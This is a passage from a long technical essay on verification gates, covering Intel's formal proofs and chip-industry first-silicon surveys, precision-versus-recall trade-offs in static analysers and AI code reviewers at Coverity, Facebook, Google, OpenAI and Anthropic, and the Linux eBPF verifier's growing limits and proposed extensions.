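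Intel concentrated on arithmetic, a focus that Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work there, trace to the Pentium bug. Their main method, symbolic simulation, runs the simulated circuit on symbols that stand for many possible inputs at once. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) possible inputs, so testing can cover only a sample of them.

Kaivola and colleagues describe how this work moved from research into production. Proofs about the Pentium Pro's arithmetic were a one-off research project. On the Pentium 4, the product team did the proofs itself and kept them up to date. For the Core i7, Intel went further and stopped using coverage-driven testing, its usual main method, anywhere in the execution cluster, the part of the chip that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. Engineers reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every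 week.

The project took about 20 person-years, the same as one estimate for the first seL4 proof. But Intel would have needed a testing team of similar size anyway, so proof added little labor. Three faults in the cluster reached the first chips, fewer than in any other cluster. One was missed because a specification was incomplete. Another was in logic that the team had not yet verified at tape-out. In the third case, the cluster correctly followed an agreed protocol that was wrong. Better proof software would therefore have helped with at most one of the three. Intel has nevertheless used formal verification on execution clusters in virtually every Core processor project for two decades, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021).

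### Nearly twenty years of surveys

Intel is only one company, and its mistakes are unusually expensive. The best long-term record for the whole industry is a survey that Wilson Research Group has run roughly every two years since 2007, first for Mentor Graphics and later for Siemens. Its headline measure is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose chip reaches production without a respin.

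Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* gives results for 2007 to 2016. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) reports that year's success rate as the lowest in twenty years. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* covers the 2024 results, which were lower still. Siemens published the latest survey in September 2026.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule | Project time spent on verification |
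|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 30% | 68% | 46% |
| 2012 | about 30% | 67% | 56% |
| 2014 | about 30% | 61% | 56% |
| 2016 | about 30% | 69% | 55% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | not given |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% | not given |
| 2026 | 5% | most | 49% |

Verification's share of project time has changed little since 2012, but the number of people doing it has grown. Foster reports that the average project had 7.8 designers and 4.8 verification engineers at its peak in 2007, and 10.5 designers and 11.6 verification engineers in 2016. Designers also spent nearly half their time on verification. If peak staffing is representative, projects spent about two hours on verification for every hour of design in 2007, and about three in 2016.

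Hiring then slowed. Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, reports average growth since 2007 of 2.7% a year for designers and 6.2% for verification engineers. At those rates, the average project had nearly 12 designers and nearly 12 verification engineers by 2022, so the number of verification engineers per project had hardly grown in six years. Processor projects are an exception to this even ratio, often with five verification engineers for each designer.

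Use of formal tools kept rising. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that by 2022, 35% of projects used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal applications. Siemens' *Part 9* puts their growth since 2012 at 4.2% and 6% a year, which implies that about 23% and 18% of projects used them in 2012. The automatic applications make formal methods much easier to use because they come with ready-made checks, such as whether the parts of a chip are connected correctly, and engineers need no special training to run them. They accounted for about half of reported formal use, according to SemiWiki. Some companies that began with these applications later adopted full property checking, which is more demanding.

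Even with better tools, debugging took 39% of verification engineers' time in 2016 and, according to SemiWiki, 47% in 2022. When a tool finds more faults, engineers have more to explain and fix.

In the 2022 survey, 21% of chip projects reported using data mining or AI, not counting features built into vendors' tools, according to SemiWiki. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI beyond trials or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work, according to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026). They used it mainly for debugging, writing tests and analysing test coverage. Their main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, poor data and lack of trust in the results, while cost ranked lower. The survey counted established machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% doesn't show how many teams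 used language models or agents.

### Did the tools lose the race?

Siemens changed how it found survey participants, which is the first difficulty with the apparent evidence from the success rate that complexity is overtaking the tools. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the surveys up to 2022 drew on industry mailing lists, while those of 2024 and 2026 used a commercial sample provider that screened people for relevant experience. Siemens advises caution in comparing numbers across the change. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) conflicts with the 2026 account, describing that year's sample as coming from industry lists.

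However, only the fall from 24% to 14% coincides with the change in method. The success rate had already dropped from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 under the old method (Flaherty, *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*), and it fell from 14.4% to 5% under the new one. That last drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the 2026 sample included 320 people working on conventional chips. If all of them answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, with a sampling error of roughly 2.4 percentage points either way.

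A different mix of projects could matter more. Many of the 2026 participants worked on central processors, graphics processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. But even if such projects never succeeded first time and all others succeeded as often as before, the share of other projects would have to shrink by about two-thirds in two years for the average success rate to fall from 14.4% to 5%. The mix may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

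Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own, and Foster argues that they underestimate verification because they lack the experience of established chipmakers. If these newcomers need more respins, the average first-time success rate can fall even while the tools improve and every experienced company does as well as before. An older result supports the idea that practice matters. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) reports that in the 2014 survey, 34% of the largest designs worked first time, compared with 27% of the smallest. Foster suggested that one possible reason was that teams with small designs were less likely to use standard verification techniques.

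First-silicon success is also a crude measure of how well verification tools work. In 2022, only about half of the failures came from logic or functional flaws, according to SemiWiki. Others involved analog circuits, power consumption or manufacturing yield, which a proof about logic does not cover. Some companies also plan for respins from the start, so their projects count as first-silicon failures even when they go to plan. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another toolmaker, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

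Siemens has a commercial interest in the alarming reading. Foster's article on inexperienced companies ends by recommending Siemens products, and the executive Flaherty quotes gave the figures while presenting new AI verification tools. But the same survey series reported a fairly stable success rate for more than a decade, when bad news would have been just as useful for sales. Foster also cautions in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that the survey does not show that processors, AI acceleration, security requirements or any other single factor lowered the success rate.

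### Spending better tools on harder chips

The stable years suggest another explanation. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts first-silicon success at 30% to 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018. Companies invested heavily in verification over that period, but their chips were no more likely to work the first time. The chips were also becoming more complex. Foster reports that 52% of designs contained an embedded processor in 2004 and 72% in 2016, and the 2026 survey puts the share at 97%. Companies may have used each improvement in verification to attempt more complex designs at about the same risk, much as Linux developers kept raising the limits of the eBPF verifier, a software checker.

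A fall in the success rate from 30% to 5% is compatible with much better verification tools. Suppose serious faults escape verification independently of one another, with an average of λ per chip. The chance that none escapes is then $e^{-\lambda}$. A success rate of 30% corresponds to an average of 1.2 escaped faults, and a rate of 5% to 3.0, which is 2.5 times as many. If more complex chips led designers to introduce ten times as many faults per chip (an invented figure), the share that verification missed would have to fall by three quarters to produce those rates.

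This explanation fits the years up to 2020 better than the years since. If companies had kept using better tools to build harder chips at the same level of risk, the success rate should have stayed near 30%. Either they began to accept more risk, or they misjudged how hard the new chips would be.

Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) supports the second possibility. It describes blocks that each pass their formal checks but fail when combined, because of faults in how hardware, software and power management interact. Intel's faulty protocol was a small example. Tools that make it easier to prove individual blocks correct do little to catch such faults unless someone also specifies how the blocks should work together.

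Some evidence supports the first possibility as well. Matt Graham of Cadence, which also sells design tools, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without hiring staff to match. Even if a tool halved the verification effort for each chip, a company that made six times as many chips would need three times the total effort.

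### What gave way

The share of projects running late rose from 66% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, although the change in recruitment between those years means the figures may not be fully comparable. Companies first added staff to handle the load, but staffing per project then almost stopped growing. The most visible change was in respins, or repeat manufacturing runs. Paying for a respin lets a company send a less finished design to the factory while keeping its standard for production. This can be a sensible way to test, since a real chip runs about a billion times faster than a full simulation.

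There is much less evidence that companies lowered their sign-off standards, the conditions a design must meet before tape-out. Intel sent the Core i7 to the factory with some proofs unfinished, including most of those about the cluster's stored state. It completed them before the design reached production quality, so the gate before production was stricter than the gate before tape-out. Ashish Darbari, whose company Axiomise sells formal verification services, told Semiconductor Engineering that his staff repeatedly find error cases that designers ran out of time to check. Such gaps could come from a lowered standard or from one that never covered those cases. Siemens' industry surveys up to 2022 show steady use of simulation-based techniques and growing use of formal tools, so the industry doesn't appear to be checking less.

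Light verification is more common where mistakes cost less. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so correcting a fault needs no new masks, though it can still be expensive once the product is in use. Siemens' *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that many FPGA teams do as little verification as possible before trying the design in the laboratory. In 2016, 78% of FPGA projects had significant bugs in the finished product. In 2026, after the change in recruitment, the figure was 98%. Minimal checking had worked for simpler FPGAs, and many teams kept it instead of introducing a strict gate as their designs grew to include processors and software.

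## Bug finders at Coverity, Facebook and OpenAI: acceptance gained by reporting less

Few software teams have run a proof gate or paid for a respin, but many run bug finders, also called static analysers, which read source code without running it and list the places that look wrong. Unlike a proof gate, a bug finder passes any code it does not flag. Its makers can therefore make it more pleasant to use by having it report less, and users will not see the faults it stops reporting.

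Engineers describe this trade-off using precision, the share of a checker's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real faults that it reports. A checker that reports only near-certain faults has high precision and low recall. Raising precision this way loosens the check, even if users are happier, because more faulty code gets through. Other improvements, such as better-timed reports or clearer explanations, make a checker easier to use without hiding any faults.

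### Why Coverity held back bugs it could find

Coverity started selling its bug finder in 2002, and by December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, report that users started to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false alarms, so real bugs got lost among the false ones. Distrust then led them to dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. Early reports mattered most, and about three false alarms at the start could be enough for people to give up on the tool.

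Users also rejected true reports that they did not understand. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard lets a program write one place past the end of an array. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20% for its established checks, and it usually chose to miss some bugs rather than raise more false alarms. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors fairly easily, but many users could not follow the explanation.

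Some customers did not want a tool that found more errors. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the staff gradually fixed about 1,200 of them. After the company upgraded to version 3.6, the tool reported 3,600. The manager was furious, both because the upgrade seemed to undo the staff's work and because the old version had missed so much. Some companies never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade shortly before a release, and Coverity saw this most often at companies that used the tool to gate releases. A new version could block a product that had passed the week before, so their caution is understandable, but it left them using an outdated version when they relied on the tool most.

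Coverity adapted by trying to change no more than 5% of the reported errors with each new version, which ruled out many kinds of better analysis. These gates fell behind what the technology could do, even though nobody had loosened them.

The 30% figure is a vendor's rule of thumb, and Bessey and colleagues themselves warn against drawing lessons from a single product. Facebook's experience suggests that a low rate of false alarms isn't enough anyway.

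### The same analysis at a better time

Facebook's bug finder, Infer, at first ran every night on the company's whole Android codebase. Its developers believed that fewer than 20% of its reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target. They assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the programmers fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the share of issues programmers fixed rose from near zero to over 70%, with the same analysis and rate of false alarms.

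Facebook's programmers gave two reasons. A report from the nightly list interrupted their work and made them recall other code, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code the report concerned. The nightly reports also often went to someone with no current connection to the problem.

The comparison is imperfect because the first attempt involved very few issues and the two methods showed people different bugs. The nightly run covered old code, including faults that had caused no visible trouble, while the comments covered only faults that a change had just introduced. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, report that Google developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Part of Facebook's improvement may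 therefore have come from showing more relevant bugs. Still, the move did not make Infer less sensitive to faults in new code, and Facebook also kept running it on the whole codebase.

Comments during review are useful only if they arrive quickly. Infer aims to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, while a run on a whole app can take over an hour. It saves time by summarising what each procedure does, so that it does not have to reanalyse all the others when one changes.

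Facebook also spared programmers from weak reports without discarding them. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, comments directly on a change only for categories of fault where its reports are very reliable. Less certain alarms go to the security engineer on call, and the rest go onto a list that security specialists work through later. In one six-month period, Zoncolan's checks on new changes prevented 211 severe problems, and specialists found another 122 through the list. If Facebook had silenced the weaker alarms, it would have missed many of those 122. This arrangement preserves recall only as long as the specialists can keep up with the list.

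### Google's limit on unhelpful reports

Google tried three times to use a bug finder called FindBugs, and failed each time. During the second attempt, in May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on its warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but only 640 led to a fix.

Google then set different standards for different points in a programmer's work. A check may stop code from compiling only if it never flags correct code and the mistake is easy to fix. Before switching on such a check, Google's engineers correct every existing violation in the codebase, so that old mistakes don't interrupt anyone's work. Google chose to block code because programmers had ignored warnings. Better usability allowed it to tighten enforcement by turning a warning into a block, but only for mistakes that a simple tool can detect reliably.

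Google sets a looser limit for checks that comment during code review. Up to 10% of their reports may be what it calls effective false positives, which are reports that lead to no useful action, including real faults that a programmer misunderstood and left alone. Each comment has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons, and if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for an analyser goes above 10%, Google disables the analyser until its authors improve it. In January 2018 people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers and matched the limits at other companies.

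How a team gets under such a limit matters. For example, one check flagged calls that gave too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone complained that the check had miscounted. It was right every time, because the function recognised only one kind of placeholder and the programmers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to explain this. Removing the check would also have stopped them, so a fall in complaints doesn't by itself show whether a checker has become clearer or weaker.

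### OpenAI puts a price on each comment

Language models can look for a much wider range of faults than these older tools, but they can also produce many more doubtful comments. OpenAI trained a version of its coding agent, Codex, to review pull requests, which are proposed code changes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say they accepted "modestly reduced recall in exchange for high signal quality and developer trust". They reasoned that people will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard even if it is technically sound.

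Reporting less can be worthwhile when people are free to ignore the comments. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of faults but makes so many false complaints that programmers read only 30% of its comments. They then see 24% of the faults. If another reviewer finds only 50% of faults but programmers read 90% of its comments, they see 45%, nearly twice as many.

OpenAI's rule is to make comments that maximise

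$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

The first term is the cost that a correct comment saves, multiplied by the chance that the comment is correct. The second is the human effort of checking the comment, which someone must spend either way. The last is the further damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust, multiplied by its probability. If S, V and F stand for the three costs, a comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is above

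$$p^{*} = \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 5, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 10. The threshold is then 15/70, or about 21%. Now suppose people have so many changes to review that their attention becomes scarcer, and the last two figures rise to 15 and 20. The threshold becomes 35/80, or about 44%. If the reviewer has 100 suspicions that each have a 30% chance of being right, it shows them all in the first case and none in the second, so about 30 real faults go unreported. A growing volume of work can therefore loosen this kind of check even when the reviewer is as good at finding bugs as before and nobody has changed the rule.

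The threshold also depends heavily on how much harm a fault would do. If a correct comment saves 600 minutes instead of 60, the threshold falls below 6% even with the higher figures for attention. Facebook applied the same reasoning when it tolerated more false alarms about security than about style. But the calculation is right only if S includes the harm to users. A team that counts only its own debugging time will suppress too many comments, and may find bypassing a gate worthwhile for the same reason.

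Teams can give OpenAI's code reviewer written instructions that trade recall against precision, from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible. Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code improved both, because it could test possible faults instead of guessing from the changed lines. By default, the reviewer posts only problems in its two highest priority classes on GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

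### What acceptance rates leave out

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, and 46% of these comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code.

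We can learn little about recall from these rates, because faults that the reviewer misses don't affect them. OpenAI tested recall on faults that people had already confirmed, and the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues feared. The test left out any faults that both the reviewer and people had missed.

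Acceptance also depends on what a reviewer comments on. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by Codex. But comments about faults in what the code does made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments and only 18.1% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were suggestions about documentation and style. A company that judged reviewers by acceptance alone might choose one that makes easier suggestions.

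The same study supports Google's emphasis on ready-made fixes. Comments that included replacement code were more likely to be resolved, and no other feature predicted resolution as strongly. Long and complex comments were less likely to be resolved. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, they most often said that the code was deliberately written that way or that the suggestion was wrong.

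Written guidance can help with deliberate choices that look like mistakes, and can also reveal faults that the code alone does not show. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes a harmless-looking rename that would have cut off another OpenAI product. In OpenAI's tests, adding such local rules raised the reviewer's recall of required findings from 58.3% to 98%. However, someone has to write the rules and keep them current, much as with a specification. Broad rules produced noise, and Srikanth advises teams to narrow or remove the ones that keep doing so.

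OpenAI's weekly pull requests more than doubled in roughly the three quarters before July 2026. There is little sign that AI review alone makes such growth manageable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. Teams under the most pressure may have adopted it first, which could hide a benefit. At another company, AI review has largely replaced human review.

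### Paying for precision with computing

A review tool can also use more computing time to check suspected bugs before reporting them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a product that does this. Several agents search a pull request for bugs, and a separate step tests each suspected bug against the code's behaviour. Within Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, while engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Engineers may not mark every wrong finding, so the true error rate could be higher. Even so, the product seems to have produced many more useful comments without many false ones.

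Each review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, so reviewing the invented company's 4,000 weekly changes would cost between $60,000 and $100,000 a week. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the check doesn't block merges by default, so its results are only advice unless a team decides otherwise.

The Chinese technology company Tencent requires developers to examine every alarm from its bug finder, and a second person examines each one they dismiss. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 of these alarms and found that 328, or 76%, were false. By Coverity's rule of thumb, developers would have stopped reading them, but Tencent required them to continue. The company kept a sensitive checker in use, and people spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm.

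Du and colleagues then had language models judge whether the sequence of steps behind each alarm could really happen. With Claude Opus 4, their best method removed 94% of the false alarms for about 12 cents per alarm, but it also removed 12% of the real bugs. At 15 minutes per alarm, this would cut the total reading time from about 108 hours to 28 and hide about 13 of the 105 real bugs, saving roughly six hours per hidden bug. With GPT-4o, the method removed 98% of the false alarms and 25% of the real bugs. Compared with Claude Opus 4, that would save just under seven more hours and hide about 14 more bugs, which would be worthwhile only if finding a real bug were worth less than half an hour of reading. Newer models may do better, and Tencent could send the rejected alarms to specialists, as Facebook does, instead of discarding them.

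Attention matters less when an AI agent reads the comments. While training its models to write code, OpenAI uses a different checker that is deliberately over-sensitive, because no person has to read its false alarms. The same reasoning could apply to a repair loop in everyday work. If checking a comment took an agent the equivalent of half a minute, and a false alarm wasted five minutes because the agent sometimes "fixed" correct code, the threshold for a comment that might save an hour would fall to about 8%. A team could then show the agent many suspicions that it would never show a person, and it would have less reason to loosen the check as volume grew.

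## The Linux eBPF verifier: a strict gate whose limits kept rising

The makers of a strict gate cannot win users over by reporting fewer problems, as the makers of bug finders did. eBPF lets people load small programs into the running Linux kernel to filter network traffic, watch for attacks or measure performance. A faulty program could crash the machine or leak its secrets, so the kernel first checks each one with a verifier, which rejects any program it cannot show to be safe.

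According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a program must finish within a reasonable time, stay inside the memory it may use, and never read memory that hasn't been written to. A program that passes runs at full speed, without slow runtime checks.

Kernel developers set these rules once for each type of program, so nobody reviews a specification for every change. The review time s in the invented company's formula is therefore zero, and checking a thousand more programs takes only machine time unless the verifier rejects some of them. Pressure on this gate comes from the complexity of individual programs.

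### How a safe program fails

The verifier works through a program one instruction at a time and records what it can establish about each register, a slot where the processor holds a value. For example, it may have established that a register holds a whole number from 10 to 30. If the program then tests whether the number is above 20, the verifier follows one path with the range 21 to 30 and another with 10 to 20, and it accepts the program only if every path is safe.

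These ranges are approximations, and they can lose facts that a person would see at once. *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Hao Sun, 2025), a proposed set of kernel changes, describes a program that writes to a 501-byte table. The program copies a number, isolates the lower half of the copy, and continues only if the result is at most 499. It then uses the last nine binary digits of the original number as the position in the table. Nine binary digits can represent 0 to 511, but the earlier test has ruled out everything above 499, so the write is safe.

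The verifier rejected the program. It can link a register to a plain copy, but the arithmetic that isolated the lower half broke the link, so the test narrowed the copy's range and left the original's unchanged. The verifier therefore calculated a possible position of 511, which is outside the table.

### Why a short loop can cost a million steps

The verifier can also reject a correct program because checking it takes too many steps. The limit is one million, and each step examines one instruction on one path. Branches multiply the paths, and the verifier checks each iteration of a loop separately. A loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times takes at least 2,000 steps, and branches inside it can add more.

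The verifier saves steps by pruning, which means skipping the rest of a path when it reaches a point in the program with the same recorded facts as on an earlier visit. Small differences in how a programmer arranges the code can determine whether pruning works.

In *BPF verifier complexity limit*, the programmer viveksb007 (2026) demonstrates a 38-instruction program that exhausted the verifier's budget. The program has an outer loop of 280 rounds around an inner loop of 300, so the inner loop runs 84,000 times, and the verifier used about 13 steps each time. Pruning did not help because the recorded facts included the outer loop's counter, which changed on every round of that loop.

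When viveksb007 compiled the inner loop as a separate function, the verifier no longer compared the counter at that point. It checked the inner loop once, and the program passed after 6,742 steps. The first version had passed with 255 outer rounds, after 997,068 steps, but failed with 256. A programmer who added one round to a working program would have had little reason to suspect that the arrangement of the functions had caused the failure.

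### Ten years of relief

The first limits were much tighter. Cilium, a networking project that is one of eBPF's heaviest users, gives the history of the size limit in *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2021).

| Kernel version | Year | Budget in steps | Maximum program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.18 | 2014 | 32,768 | 4,096 instructions |
| 4.7 | 2016 | about 64,000 | 4,096 |
| 4.12 | 2017 | about 96,000 | 4,096 |
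| 4.14 | 2017 | about 128,000 | 4,096 |
| 5.2 | 2019 | 1,000,000 | no separate limit for privileged users |

Until version 5.3, also in 2019, the verifier rejected every program with a loop. This guaranteed that programs would finish, but *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (Corbet, 2018) describes how it also excluded a wide range of useful ones. Programmers got around the ban by having the compiler write out each round of the loop in full, which made programs longer and did not always work. Since 5.3 the verifier has accepted loops that it can follow to the end.

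Linux 5.6, released in 2020, let programmers mark functions for separate checking. The verifier checks such a function once, however many times the program calls it, and assumes nothing about the values it will receive. This saves steps, but the verifier can reject a safe program if the function is safe only for the values the program actually passes.

The budget has stayed at a million instructions since 2019. Since then, relief has come mostly from reducing the work each check takes, and the *state pruning timeline* (2026) lists dozens of changes that affected that work up to the end of 2025. Programmers can also use an older method, tail calls, to split a program into several that hand over to one another. The verifier checks each part separately, with its own budget.

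### Programs grew into the space

In 2025 Alexei Starovoitov, one of the verifier's maintainers, remarked that a limit of one million had felt big in 2019 but that programs now hit it often. That limit was 31 times the original, and some users had reached it within about six years.

Part of the explanation is that each additional independent branch doubles the number of paths. Without pruning, a limit 31 times as high therefore allows only about five more branches. If one loop is nested inside another, each can run only about 5.5 times as many iterations. Raising the limit thus helps long, simple programs much more than intricate ones.

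People also started to use eBPF for harder jobs. An LWN report on Starovoitov's account of recent work describes a push to let eBPF programs take over process scheduling, which determines which task runs next. That project drove many new features, and later additions moved eBPF towards supporting arbitrary algorithms and data structures. Chip companies similarly used better verification tools to take on harder chips.

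But most programs are far below the limit. Eduard Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, tested a new method on 6,705 programs, of which only 382 needed more than 10,000 steps, or 1% of the million-step limit. Most of the programs were the kernel's own small tests. Among the rest, which came from Meta, Cilium and a set of schedulers, 16% needed more than 10,000 steps, as did 31% of Cilium's alone. Cilium's statement in 2021 that a million was enough for most uses and Starovoitov's complaint in 2025 can both be right, because the pressure comes from a minority of demanding users, including some of the most important ones.

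Any given program now meets much less friction from the verifier, even though programmers still hit its limit. Someone whose nested loops exhaust the budget in 2026 is writing a program that the 2018 verifier would have refused as soon as it found a loop. Programmers have used the extra room to attempt more, so a maintainer who counts complaints might see little improvement.

### A sharper check and a weaker check

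A verifier may accept more programs because it has become better at recognising safe ones or because its checks have become weaker. A perfectly reliable verifier accepts only programs that obey the safety rules, but it may also reject some that obey them. A sharper check accepts some of these wrongly rejected programs without changing the rules. A weaker check either relaxes the rules, so that more programs satisfy them, or accepts programs that break them.

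Better pruning and range tracking are attempts to make the check more precise. So is most of the increase in the step limit, since the verifier must still approve every memory access in a program that needs 900,000 steps.

The budget and the length limit were also meant to keep programs from holding up the kernel. When programs could have no loops and at most 4,096 instructions, a single run could execute no more than 4,096 instructions, leaving aside calls to other code. Today's programs can run for much longer. The separate-function version of viveksb007's program passes after 6,742 steps of checking, yet it goes round its inner loop 84,000 times each time it runs. The kernel developers thus deliberately loosened the gate on running time but kept the rules on memory safety.

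The developers also withheld some of these gains from unprivileged users, who still cannot load programs longer than 4,096 instructions. The verifier removes unreachable code only from privileged users' programs, because a mistake in that step could open a security hole. In version 6.3 the developers relaxed one of the pruning comparisons, but only for programs with an extra permission. The Linux Foundation's *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF* reports a recommendation to go further and disable eBPF for unprivileged users by default.

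This seems a sensible way to loosen a gate, because the maintainers could loosen it for demanding users without doing so for everyone. An administrator who can load eBPF programs can usually damage the machine in other ways, so the verifier mainly catches that person's accidents, whereas an unprivileged user may be an attacker.

### Finding the proof outside the kernel

Making the verifier more sophisticated can reduce false rejections, but it also adds code. By version 6.11 the verifier had more than 22,000 lines, eleven times as many as in 2014, all of them in the trusted base. Sun argues that its parts are also closely interdependent, so a developer who makes it track one more fact has to work out how every instruction affects that fact and how the fact affects pruning.

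*Prove It to the Kernel* (Sun and Su, 2025) proposes leaving the difficult reasoning to an ordinary program outside the kernel. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it goes back over the relevant part of the path and records exactly what the instructions calculate. It turns this into a logical statement that, if true, would remove the reason for rejection, such as "this path can never happen". A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof and sends back any it finds. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, continues verification from where it stopped.

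In one of Sun's examples, a program shifts an unknown number so that only its sign remains, which gives 0 or −1. It then combines the result with −134, which can give only 0 or −134. A later branch contains unsafe code, but it runs only if the result is −136, so no run can reach it. The verifier's approximate ranges allowed −136, so it rejected the program. The solver's proof that the branch was unreachable took 715 steps and about 17 kilobytes.

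The kernel does not have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules, and each rule can be understood and tested on its own. It checked the largest proofs, which were more than 8 megabytes, in about three seconds.

With the new mechanism, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Starovoitov questioned how varied these programs were. The project's public collection held about 1,500 files, and many of the failures looked alike. Sun replied that the researchers had compiled the same source code with different compiler settings and had removed files that led the verifier through the same analysis. The 512 programs are therefore compiled versions of a smaller number of source programs. They come from software that people use, but the 79% doesn't measure what share of programmers' everyday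 rejections would disappear.

The design is a stricter check in that a program passes only with a proof. But it also adds to the trusted base, because the kernel has to generate the correct statement to prove. If the kernel recorded an instruction's effect incorrectly, the solver could return a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Zingerman's method changes the verifier itself so that it can check loops in fewer steps. Before the main check, a first pass computes how each register changes with each iteration of a loop. If a counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 until it reaches 1,000, the verifier can treat it as any value from 0 to 999 and check the loop in two visits instead of a thousand. Of the 382 complex programs, 89 needed less than half as many steps as before, and the largest reduction was 96%.

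However, 38 programs that used to pass now failed, and some that still passed needed five to eleven times as many steps. Treating the counter as a range can backfire when another value in the loop changes unpredictably, because the verifier then has to consider that the program might leave the loop after any round. A programmer whose working software stops loading after a kernel upgrade would have the same complaint as Coverity's customers.

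The prototype also assumes that when a program stores a register's value in memory, nothing else overwrites it. If that assumption fails, the analysis gives a wrong answer. Zingerman lists this as work still to do. Until it is done, a change meant to make the check more precise could accidentally weaken it.

### Checking while the program runs

Some facts are easier to check while a program runs than to prove beforehand. *ePass* (Huang, 2025) describes a tool that adds such checks to programs the verifier has rejected. If the verifier cannot show that a loop ends soon enough, the tool inserts a counter that stops the program after a set number of instructions. The verifier then checks the altered program. Of 23 safe programs that the verifier had rejected, 21 passed with the added checks. In tests on programs that process network packets, the checks reduced speed by less than 2% on average.

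In 2026 the project's developers redesigned the tool around a repair loop with a limited number of attempts, according to the eBPF Foundation. No language model is involved.

Huang's approach keeps the kernel safe but guarantees the programmer less. A program that passes the verifier without an added counter will run to the end, but one that needs a counter may stop halfway, which could matter a good deal if it was blocking an attack. The approach does spare programmers from rewriting correct code to suit the verifier, a practice that Huang says sometimes introduces new bugs.

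*Rex*, a 2025 research system, goes further and replaces the verifier. Programmers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust, and run-time checks enforce properties such as termination. This removes the mismatch between what the language allows and what the verifier can analyze, but people have to trust the Rust compiler instead.

### Faults in the gate itself

Mistakes in the verifier could increase risk even if the maintainers never meant to accept more of it. Pruning is a likely place for such mistakes. To prune more often, the verifier ignores differences between numbers that do not matter for safety. If the tracking that decides which numbers matter misses one, the verifier can skip a path that it needed to check. Version 5.3 introduced this tracking and included two corrections to it, and more corrections followed in 2022. The *state pruning timeline* also records a repair in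 version 6.7, before which the verifier did not check every round of certain repeated function calls.

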